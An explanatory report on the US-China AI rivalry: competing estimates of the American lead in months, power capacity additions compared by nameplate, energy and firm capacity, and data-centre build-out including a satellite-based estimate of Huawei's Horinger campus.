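# The United States and China in AI infrastructure, and what a lead of a few months means

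## The claim of a race, and how electricity becomes AI capability

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians and company executives often describe them as running a race. They usually give the American lead in months, meaning the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. The models depend on a supply chain of power plants, data centres and specialised chips. China adds electricity supply far faster than the United States does, while American companies have more and better chips.

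Estimates of the lead vary widely. In January 2026 President Donald Trump said several times that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact check, rated the claim half true because people close to the industry had given much smaller figures. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had said in June 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said "nanoseconds" that September, though Nvidia wanted to sell chips in China and had a commercial interest in a small gap. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said six months in January 2026, but in an interview quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* he said only that it was "maybe" a matter of months.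 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expected a Chinese company to match each new best American model after six to 18 months. The research institute Epoch AI used test results to estimate an average lead of seven months since 2023.

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI and a former head of Google China, has changed his estimate of the gap more than once. In September 2024 he said the top Chinese language models were six to nine months behind and weaker ones about 15 months, NBC DFW reported. In March 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model called R1, he said the gap was probably three months in some core technologies and that China was ahead in a few areas (*DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). By November 2026 his estimate was six to 12 months, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez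 (2026) in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. These estimates aren't directly comparable. The 2025 estimate covered only selected technologies, and the 2026 estimate compared Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with the models of the biggest American companies.

Much of the remaining disagreement arises because people are comparing different things. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Sacks applied his estimate of three to six months only to "the AI model layer". He put Nvidia about two years ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei, and the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the most advanced chips several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent. Trump's "by a lot" is therefore defensible if he meant chips, but hard to reconcile with any of the figures above if he meant models.

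Chinese state media have measured the gap by performance instead of time. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly the scores are rising. But in late November Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, suggested that a lag of three to six months could grow to about nine, as Washington tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to copy.

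### From power plant to model

Seven links connect a power plant to an AI system that somebody uses, and analysts count something different at each one.

| Link | What analysts count | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Maximum output; energy over a year | Gigawatts; terawatt-hours |
| Grid connection | Power a site may draw; time spent waiting for it | Megawatts; months or years |
| Data centre | Power available to the computers | Megawatts or gigawatts of IT power |
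| Chips | Number of chips, adjusted for performance | H100 equivalents |
| Training run | Arithmetic operations | Floating-point operations (FLOPs) |
| Model | Results on standard tests | Percent correct, or points on an index |
| Use | Downloads, users, sales | Counts; dollars |

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows, and a watt-hour is the energy that one watt delivers in an hour. A gigawatt is a billion watts and a terawatt-hour is a trillion watt-hours, so a data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours in a year.

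Confusing power with energy spoils many national comparisons. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China had added over 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. He also cited an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours in 2030. The Chinese figure is nameplate capacity, the most that the new plants can deliver under rated conditions. About 80 percent of it was solar and wind, which average far less than that over a year. The American figure is energy, equivalent to a steady draw of about 49 gigawatts. To compare them, an analyst has to multiply the Chinese capacity by its capacity factor, which is the energy a plant delivers over a year divided by what it would deliver running at nameplate capacity throughout.

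A power plant can't supply a data centre until the two are connected. American projects wait in an interconnection queue, the list of requests to join the grid. Chan asked Congress to speed up approval of these requests and to relieve shortages of transformers and high-voltage equipment. Inside the data centre, some of the electricity goes to cooling and other overhead, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computers.

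Most of those computers are AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Simply counting them is rather misleading because some chips are much more capable than others. Chan reported that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned 500,000 of its own, but he expects Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in processing performance, memory capacity and the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. Analysts therefore convert a stock of chips into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. A chip that calculates half as fast as an H100 counts as half of one. The conversion ignores memory, so it overrates chips that calculate quickly but spend much of their time waiting for data.

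Compute, the computing power that the chips supply, is used both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does, using a vast body of data. Running the model, called inference, applies the finished parameters to a request, and the compute needed grows with the number of users. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, compares the top models of 2025 using public data. The American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

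Training produces a model, which developers grade with benchmarks, standard tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The frontier is the best capability that any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders mostly see the public frontier, which leaves out models that companies have not released. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, speaking to Fox Business, compared benchmarks to college entrance tests, where a high score can reflect talent or just good preparation.

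Measures of use conflict more than any others in the chain, with downloads favouring Chinese companies and revenue favouring American ones. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Luong counted over 100,000 models that people had built on Alibaba's Qwen family. But these downloads are free, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky (2026), in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, that revenue is the better measure because people pay for what they find useful. In September 2025, annual revenue at Alibaba's entire cloud division was running at $22 billion, only part of which came from AI models. OpenAI, a much younger company that does little besides AI, reported more than $20 billion two months later. Neither downloads nor revenue measures how much useful work the models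 do.

An advantage at one stage does not produce a proportional advantage at the next. A 33-fold difference in training compute has coincided with a lag that most observers put at under a year. Efficiency is part of the explanation. Chan described how Chinese developers, short of chips, rely on designs that activate only a fraction of a model's parameters for each piece of text. He also listed smuggled chips and computing capacity abroad. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also gives a developer some of the benefit of a rival's compute without owning the chips. Three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September 2026 of distilling American models on a large scale and without authorisation. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, in The Korea Times, reports that Beijing called such accusations unfounded and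 the technique common, and accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that the gap would be bigger without it, which is compatible with Chan's view and probably right.

Washington's main tool is its export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and date in their present form from October 2022. In an interview with Tuquero, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called them "the only lever that the U.S. government has" to slow China down. The controls do not address electricity, which Miller regards as the input where the United States is least competitive.

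### What the word "race" assumes

Calling something a race assumes that the competitors want the same thing and that at some point one wins and the other loses. Trump talks as if all of that were obvious. On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of the American developer Anthropic called for a slower pace, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Later that month he said that the contest would have a winner and a loser and perhaps no second place (the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство*, 2026). At the United Nations he named the prize as superintelligence, usually taken to mean AI far beyond human ability, and rejected global controls on it, according to Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. Naming that prize does not give outsiders a way to check whether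 anyone has won.

Sacks did define winning. He told Fox Business that the United States has won if the American "stack", meaning chips and the technology that runs on them, has about 80 percent of the world market in five years, and has lost if Huawei has 80 percent. This is a contest for market share, and a model that is a few months better than its rival does not settle it, especially if the rival is free. A lead of months matters much more in the race Trump describes, though even there its value depends on what the leader could do with the time. Heim says governments and companies may also be racing towards robots, AI across the economy, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at every kind of thinking.

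Whether China is pursuing AGI is disputed. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to reach AGI, but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, research and public services. In his account, the industry is running "several different AI races" in efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots. He said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. Official documents support him. The "AI+ Initiative" that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 sets targets for using AI across the economy. Luong adds that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" means broadly capable AI in those documents, not necessarily AI that equals a human mind. English readers can therefore mistake plans for better manufacturing for an AGI programme.

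Chan's account fits the government's plans better than it fits everything Chinese companies do, and he concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI. Luong leaves open whether the emphasis on wide use is a real preference or an adjustment to scarce chips. The answer matters because only a real preference would outlast the scarcity. In chips themselves, the Chinese state is clearly trying to catch up. Chan describes the effort as "Manhattan Project-like", and in the latest Five-Year Plan the government calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the export controls. Lee thinks Chinese companies are mainly motivated by money and says their aim is "not so much to win AGI or win the race", though Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025.

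President Xi Jinping avoids talking about winning. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that competition between the two countries should be "a race of catching up with one another", and contrasted this with a wrestling match in which one side wins or loses (News India Times, *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation*, 2026). In his talks with Trump, he said that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate in AI than to compete (Xinhua, *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). That July, he had told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). One would expect the leader of the country that is behind to talk this way, but he may still be sincere.

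Other Chinese voices are less consistent. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asked whether the two powers could compete without their rivalry turning into domination. Eleven days later, China Daily celebrated a record narrow gap. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as tools that make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. That concern gives him a reason to care which country is ahead, whether or not he calls the contest a race.

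The September summit produced some common ground. Xi publicly asked that AI stay "under human control". Trump had written beforehand that he meant to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Earlier that week the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced a standing US-China AI Dialogue and proposed that the two countries notify each other of problems. By the end of the month the White House said the two countries had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents.

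Chinese developers do measure themselves against the American frontier, and at a conference in Beijing early in 2026 they were gloomier than the American executives. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder, in *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, and saw the lack of advanced chip-making machines as the main technical obstacle. Executives there blamed export controls and limited computing capacity, and said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than theirs. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng,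 had likewise said in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, and none of these complaints included electricity.

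## Power capacity: what each country adds in a year and what it can use

In 2025 China's advantage over the United States in new power plants was seven-fold or nineteen-fold, depending on the measure. Most comparisons start from the capacity addition, the total nameplate capacity of the plants that operators connect to the grid in a period, usually a calendar year. A second measure is the energy the new plants will deliver over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh), and a third is firm capacity, the supply in gigawatts (GW) that operators can count on when demand peaks, for instance on a still winter evening.

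Chinese statisticians express a power plant's annual production in full-load hours, the time it would have to run at maximum output to generate that year's electricity. *2026 年电力行业分析*, by the credit-rating agency 联合资信 (2026), gives 2025 averages from the China Electricity Council (CEC), the industry's association. Nuclear plants ran for 7,809 hours, thermal plants (mostly coal) for 4,147, hydropower for 3,367, wind for 1,979 and solar for 1,088. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a capacity factor of 89 percent for nuclear and 12 percent for solar, so one gigawatt of Chinese reactors produces as much electricity as about seven gigawatts of Chinese solar panels. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of the country's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of its output that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

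### What each country added

China connected 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to National Energy Administration (NEA) figures in AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Solar accounted for 315 GW and wind for 119 GW. Thermal plants accounted for about 93 GW, 75 percent more than in 2024, and the remaining 16 GW was mostly hydropower. Total national capacity reached 3,890 GW, up 16.1 percent from 2024. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports that developers connected more than 40 GW of solar in December alone, partly to meet deadlines.

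Construction has been much slower in 2026, partly because the government has ended fixed prices for wind and solar power and now makes operators sell on the market. China installed about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). In February the CEC expected more than 400 GW of new capacity of all kinds for the year, but by late October it had cut the forecast to more than 350 GW, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026) put total installed capacity at 4,160 GW at the end of October. The new Five-Year Plan calls for another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, or 300 GW a year, so 2025 may have been exceptional.

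American developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics office. Solar made up 27.2 GW and batteries 15 GW, and nearly all the rest was wind and gas. Developers told the agency they would add 86 GW in 2026: 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas.

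Such plans usually slip. In mid-2025 developers still expected to finish 64 GW that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025), but they finished 83 percent of it. The first half of 2026 was a record for solar, wind and batteries, but by the industry's figures developers added only about 24 GW of the 79 GW planned for the year. A single wind farm in New Mexico supplied more than a fifth of the second quarter's 17.1 GW, according to PV Tech's *US adds 17.1GW of clean power capacity in record Q2, ACP reports* (2026). Some of the hurry is also temporary. PV Tech's *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV in Q2* (2026) describes developers rushing to qualify for renewable energy tax credits that the Trump administration is phasing out.

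### Counting 2025 three ways

China's 543 GW is about ten times the American 53 GW, but the two totals cover different things. The American total includes batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. China publishes storage separately, and had more than 213 GW of it by the end of 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). The American total also omits rooftop and other small solar installations, which the Chinese total includes. The United States added 4.8 GW of small solar in the first ten months of 2025, according to EIA data in Greentech Lead's *Renewables and Battery Storage to Deliver 100% of New US Power Capacity*, or about 6 GW at an annual rate. Removing batteries and adding small solar brings the American total to 44 GW and raises the nameplate ratio to about 12.

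For energy, each source has to be multiplied by its own full-load hours.

| Source | China, GW added | Hours | TWh a year | US, GW added | Hours | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 1,088 | 343 | 33 | 1,900 | 63 |
| Wind | 119 | 1,979 | 236 | 5.6 | 3,000 | 17 |
| Thermal (gas only in the US) | 93 | 4,147 | 386 | 5.2 | 4,000 | 21 |
| Other, counted as hydropower | 16 | 3,367 | 54 | – | – | – |
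| Total | 543 | | 1,019 | 44 | | 101 |

The Chinese hours are official averages, while the American ones are rougher. pv magazine's *Solar, storage to lead record 86 GW of US capacity in 2026* (2026) gives American solar output in 2025 as 290 TWh. Working back from the industry's later count of solar farms suggests an average fleet of about 144 GW, or about 2,000 hours. The table uses 1,900 because rooftop panels generate less per gigawatt. The hours for wind and gas are assumptions, and so is the split between them, which follows their shares of the additions up to October. These uncertainties have little effect on the result. If the new gas plants ran for 6,000 hours instead of 4,000, the ratio would fall from ten to nine.

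The treatment of coal matters more. China's 93 GW of new thermal plants would in theory generate more electricity than its 315 GW of new solar, but they may mostly take running time from older plants. Thermal plants' running hours fell by 232 in 2025, and Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air told AFP to expect utilisation to plummet. If new thermal plants in both countries only displaced output from old ones, the total capacity additions would supply about 630 TWh of extra electricity in China and 80 TWh in the United States, a ratio of about eight.

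Firm capacity is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on when demand peaks and on the weather at the time. According to *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026), the CEC expected in February that 2026's additions of more than 400 GW, over 300 GW of them wind and solar, would yield only about 100 GW of "effective" generating capacity. If thermal, hydro and nuclear plants count for 90 percent of their nameplate capacity, that leaves about 3 percent for wind and solar. Applying the same shares to 2025 gives China about 111 GW of new firm capacity and the United States about 6 GW, a ratio of 19.

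The American figure is certainly too low because it excludes batteries, which can discharge at the evening peak. Those that American operators installed in the second quarter of 2026 could run at full output for 3.7 hours on average. Counting batteries at 70 percent of nameplate capacity, another assumption, raises the American total to about 16 GW and lowers the ratio to seven. That ratio is too favorable to the United States because it leaves out the batteries that China built. Every 10 GW of Chinese batteries, counted the same way, would add about 0.4 to the ratio.

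| 2025 additions | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate, official totals | 543 GW | 53 GW | 10 |
| Nameplate, same definitions | 543 GW | 44 GW | 12 |
| Energy, every plant at average hours | 1,020 TWh | 100 TWh | 10 |
| Energy, without thermal plants | 630 TWh | 80 TWh | 8 |
| Firm capacity, without batteries | 111 GW | 6 GW | 19 |
| Firm capacity, with American batteries only | 111 GW | 16 GW | 7 |

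The popular claim that China adds seven or eight times as much power capacity as the United States is at the low end for 2025 and probably too high for 2026. An analyst gets a ratio that low for 2025 only by leaving out coal or by counting batteries for only one country. If China adds 350 GW in 2026 and American developers finish between 83 and 100 percent of what they plan, China will add five or six times as much nameplate capacity, using the same definitions for both countries.

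In the 12 months to the end of September 2026, the latest for which both countries have figures, China's total capacity grew by about 416 GW, calculated from the growth rate in the business outlet Yicai's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026). That period includes China's rush at the end of 2025. The United States added 62.3 GW of renewables and batteries (UA.News, *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*, 2026), of which 18.2 GW was batteries (Voltgrid News, *EIA*, 2026). Excluding batteries and including a small net gain in fossil and nuclear plants, the United States added about 47 GW of generation, so China's increase was almost nine times as large.

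Closures widen the gap in firm capacity. China's total grew in 2025 by nearly as much as it built, so it closed very little. *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EIA expects US fossil and nuclear capacity to shrink by nearly 4.7 GW by May 2027. Without batteries, US firm additions net of closures may soon be close to zero, and the ratio of Chinese to American net additions would then show little except that American firm supply isn't growing.

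### What China can spare for computing

Growth in demand already uses most of China's new electricity. Consumption rose by about 490 TWh in 2025, or 5 percent, to 10,370 TWh. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026) reports that the extra output from wind, solar and biomass alone covered 97.1 percent of that increase. Ge Ju, an official at China's National Energy Administration, expects demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, partly because of computing, according to IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. One year of that growth is more than the 426 TWh that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030.

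Data centres still use little of China's electricity. In the first ten months of 2026, "internet data services" used 89.2 TWh, about 1 percent of national consumption, according to NEA data in etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). The category probably misses some computers that companies run in their own buildings. Its consumption grew by 40.8 percent in a year, but the increase was only 26 TWh, about 8 percent of the growth in national demand. Electric-vehicle charging grew by twice as much. Even if data services tripled, the added demand would equal at most about one year of ordinary growth in national demand.

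China has less spare capacity at the peak than its nameplate total suggests. The CEC forecast a maximum load of 1,570 to 1,630 GW for 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). That is about 40 percent of the 4,040 GW installed at mid-year, but in February the CEC warned of tight supply in parts of the south-west, centre and east. It expected new effective capacity only to match the growth in peak load. The summer peak rose by only 50 GW, about half of what that forecast implied, so the margin probably improved. This was partly because a cool summer cut household use by more than 10 percent in seven provinces. The government wants a 10 percent margin at the peak by 2030, which suggests that some regions still lack ample spare capacity.

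China generates a lot of electricity where or when it isn't needed. When the grid can't absorb wind and solar output, operators switch some of it off, which is called curtailment. 联合资信 attributes the 2025 fall in wind and solar utilization hours partly to curtailment in some regions and to weaker wind and sunshine. Utilization hours across all plants have kept falling in 2026, to 2,406 in the first ten months from 2,620 a year earlier. Some of the curtailed output would cost very little to use if there were a customer nearby.

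One remedy is to send the power to the cities. Grid companies moved 998 TWh between regions in 2025, up 7.9 percent, and completed 47,529 kilometres of lines at 220 kilovolts or above. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each exported more than 100 TWh net. Shanghai generated only 52.2 percent of the power it used, according to 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026).

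The other remedy is to move the computing. The government has designated national computing hubs, several of them in the windy and sunny west and north, and in 2025 it set a minimum share of renewable electricity for new data centres in the hubs. Since May 2025 it has let a wind or solar farm supply one customer through a private line. The customer must use at least 60 percent of what the farm could generate, and the farm must cover at least 30 percent of the customer's needs, rising to 35 percent by 2030. Most of the customer's electricity can therefore still come from the public grid, and at night much of it will come from coal.

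Long training runs suit remote sites because no user is waiting for a quick answer. Services for users in Shanghai or Shenzhen are harder to move, so surplus power in Inner Mongolia is less useful to China's AI companies than the same surplus on the coast.

Planners are also adding supply that can run through the night. *大陸用電增長 算力需求恐超過預期* (United Daily News, 2026) reports a state planning institute's forecast that 20 reactors totaling about 23 GW will start up over the next three years. If they run as many hours a year as Chinese reactors do now, they would produce as much electricity as about 168 GW of solar. The institute also warned that demand from computing could grow faster than expected.

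### What American data centres can get

The United States isn't short of energy overall. Demand grew by about 1 percent in the first half of 2026, to 2,079 TWh, while coal plants generated 10 percent less than a year earlier. That growth rate suggests an increase in demand of about 40 TWh over a full year, and the plants added in 2025 can produce about 100 TWh a year. By this rough measure, both countries are adding a little over twice what their demand growth requires, and the ten-fold gap between their additions mostly reflects how much faster Chinese demand is growing.

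The shortage is of round-the-clock power that a large new customer can get at a particular site within a year or two. Data centres concentrate demand in a few places, and each new one needs its own connection. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore told Yew and Wen that the United States does not make enough transformers and imports many, some from China.

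Gas plants would suit data centres best because they can run day and night, but developers can't get them quickly. S&P Global (2026) cites high costs and long lead times for new ones. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), an analysis for the American group Environmental Defense Fund, found that announcements of fossil plants have increased since 2022. Adjusted for capacity factor, planned gas is now comparable to planned solar and wind. The analysis also cites a shortage of gas turbines and doubts about whether the forecast demand from data centres will appear. Companies that build generators on their own sites avoid the queue for a grid connection but still have to compete for turbines.

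The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the interstate power grid, expects the United States to add 123.6 GW of renewable capacity by August 2029, but only a net 11.6 GW of fossil and nuclear capacity. If half of the 49 GW steady draw forecast for American data centres in 2030 is new demand, it would require about 24 GW around the clock, or 213 TWh a year. The new renewable plants could generate about 250 TWh a year if they ran for the equivalent of 2,000 hours at full output, but they could not supply it around the clock. The new fossil and nuclear capacity would cover less than half of the 24 GW, and other demand will grow as well.

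Batteries close part of this gap. Developers plan to install another 24.3 GW of batteries by September 2027 and increasingly put them beside new solar farms, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). A battery that can discharge for about four hours can carry solar power into the evening, but it can't cover a windless winter night. A data centre that agreed to cut its use for a few dozen hours a year would be much easier to connect, since the grid is under serious strain only at peaks, but its operator would have to be willing to leave expensive chips idle.

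### Whether electricity will decide the contest

Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has warned Washington of an "electron gap" and said that the United States cannot keep its advantage in AI if the gap persists while rules hold up new power plants. Elon Musk thinks the supply of power is the main limit on AI. He expects China's computing power to "far exceed the rest of the world" in time, partly because China is building power plants so much faster. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that the United States needed energy of every kind, and quickly. All three have some interest in the matter, and OpenAI and Musk's companies would benefit directly from faster permits, though that doesn't make them wrong.

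The argument that China's power supply gives it an advantage in AI is strongest over several years. Companies replace chips as they wear out or become obsolete, but a grid takes a decade to expand. A country that builds power ahead of demand can therefore fill new data centres as soon as it has the chips. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. If its chip makers caught up, American companies would be waiting for grid connections while Chinese companies were not.

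The contrary argument is that the computing power a country can use is limited by whichever runs out first, its chips or the electricity to run them. If chips are the limit, another gigawatt of wind in Inner Mongolia adds nothing. This looks like China's position today, since its data services use about 1 percent of its electricity and its AI executives complain about chips. The United States needs about a tenth of its own electricity for data centres by 2030, not enough to match China's total output, and the companies that want it can pay. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a high price for bulk power, a year of electricity for a one-gigawatt site would cost less than $900 million, while the site's chips and buildings cost tens of billions. Companies with that much at stake will accept expensive on-site generators, or build in another country, before they leave chips unused.

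Both sides can be right about different years, because they disagree about whether China's chip supply will grow faster than American utilities can connect new sites. Chinese chips also need more electricity for the same work, which would use up some of China's power advantage. For now the evidence favours the sceptics, because China has had the larger electricity supply for years without gaining the larger stock of computing power. A power shortage is more likely to slow American companies than to put Chinese ones ahead, at least until Chinese factories can make far more chips. If that happens, the firm capacity that China is adding now will matter much more than the nameplate totals that both governments publish.

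## Data centres: how fast they are built and how large they are

How long a data centre takes to build depends on which start and end dates are used. Epoch AI, which tracks large sites by satellite, counts from when workers begin clearing land or a local permit shows that construction has begun. It dates first power from evidence that computers are running. Without direct evidence, it adds 150 days to the date when builders finished the roof, the usual time for installing racks and networks, and assumes a later date if it can't see cooling equipment. Full load means that every planned building is running, but companies keep adding buildings, so Epoch AI records when a site can draw one gigawatt in total. Sharp satellite images are infrequent, so any of these dates could be wrong by a month or two.

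Data centre capacity figures can refer to any of four stages. Announced capacity is what a company or government has promised. Capacity is under construction once crews are clearing land or putting up walls. Powered capacity is the number of megawatts (MW) that the installed electrical and cooling equipment can support. Occupied capacity is the part of powered capacity that has chips in the racks, and only this part can train or run a model.

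Developers announce far more data centre capacity than they build. By January 2026 large customers, most of them data centres, had asked for more than 230 GW of connections to the Texas grid, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), although demand in the state has never exceeded 85 GW. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counts more than 250 Chinese AI data centres, but this includes both finished sites and ones that developers had only announced by mid-2024. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster, which would have about six times the capacity now running at Huawei's large campus in Inner Mongolia.

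### National totals and the largest sites

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Electricity use by those built for AI grew 50 percent. US electricity demand grew 2 percent that year, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres' share of the increase was roughly 40 TWh, equal to a steady draw of 4.6 GW. Electricity use by China's "internet data services" grew at an annual rate of about 31 TWh in 2026, equal to a steady draw of 3.6 GW.

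Those two increases are surprisingly close, though they cover different years and define the sector differently, and much of the electricity in both runs ordinary websites and company software. They suggest that China isn't far behind in adding data-centre power of all kinds. It trails in the large, dense sites that hold AI chips.

Epoch AI's database of those sites listed 99 at the end of November 2026, with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. Epoch AI thinks it has found 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and it has looked hardest in the United States, so the database can't be used to work out a total for China. An earlier dataset of AI supercomputers put the American share of computing power at about 75 percent in 2025 and the Chinese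 share at 15 percent, according to Epoch AI. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives similar shares of 70 and 15 percent, but adds that RAND, an American research organisation, thinks the gap in high-performance clusters could be tenfold.

The largest sites are easier to compare because they are hard to hide.

| Site | Owner | IT power running | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
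| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, held it with 80,000 H100 equivalents. The Chinese site at Horinger reached the same size two years later, in August 2026. A June 2026 version of the data had credited Alibaba's site at Zhangbei with 130,000 by January, which would shorten China's lag to a little over a year. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later finding that only two of the other Chinese sites it had reviewed in depth, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

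The size of a single site matters most for training the largest models. China has also registered 42 clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to the IEA. Clusters spread across different sites can serve users well.

### Horinger, measured from above

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) worked out the size of Huawei's campus mainly from satellite images. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs in the south and west zones, but the north zone has very few. AI servers use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average and need correspondingly more cooling, so Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone and counted four apparently complete buildings in the other two.

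The next step was to estimate the buildings' IT power from their cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit removes, based on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Analysts multiply this figure by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result for the four buildings was 286 MW of IT power.

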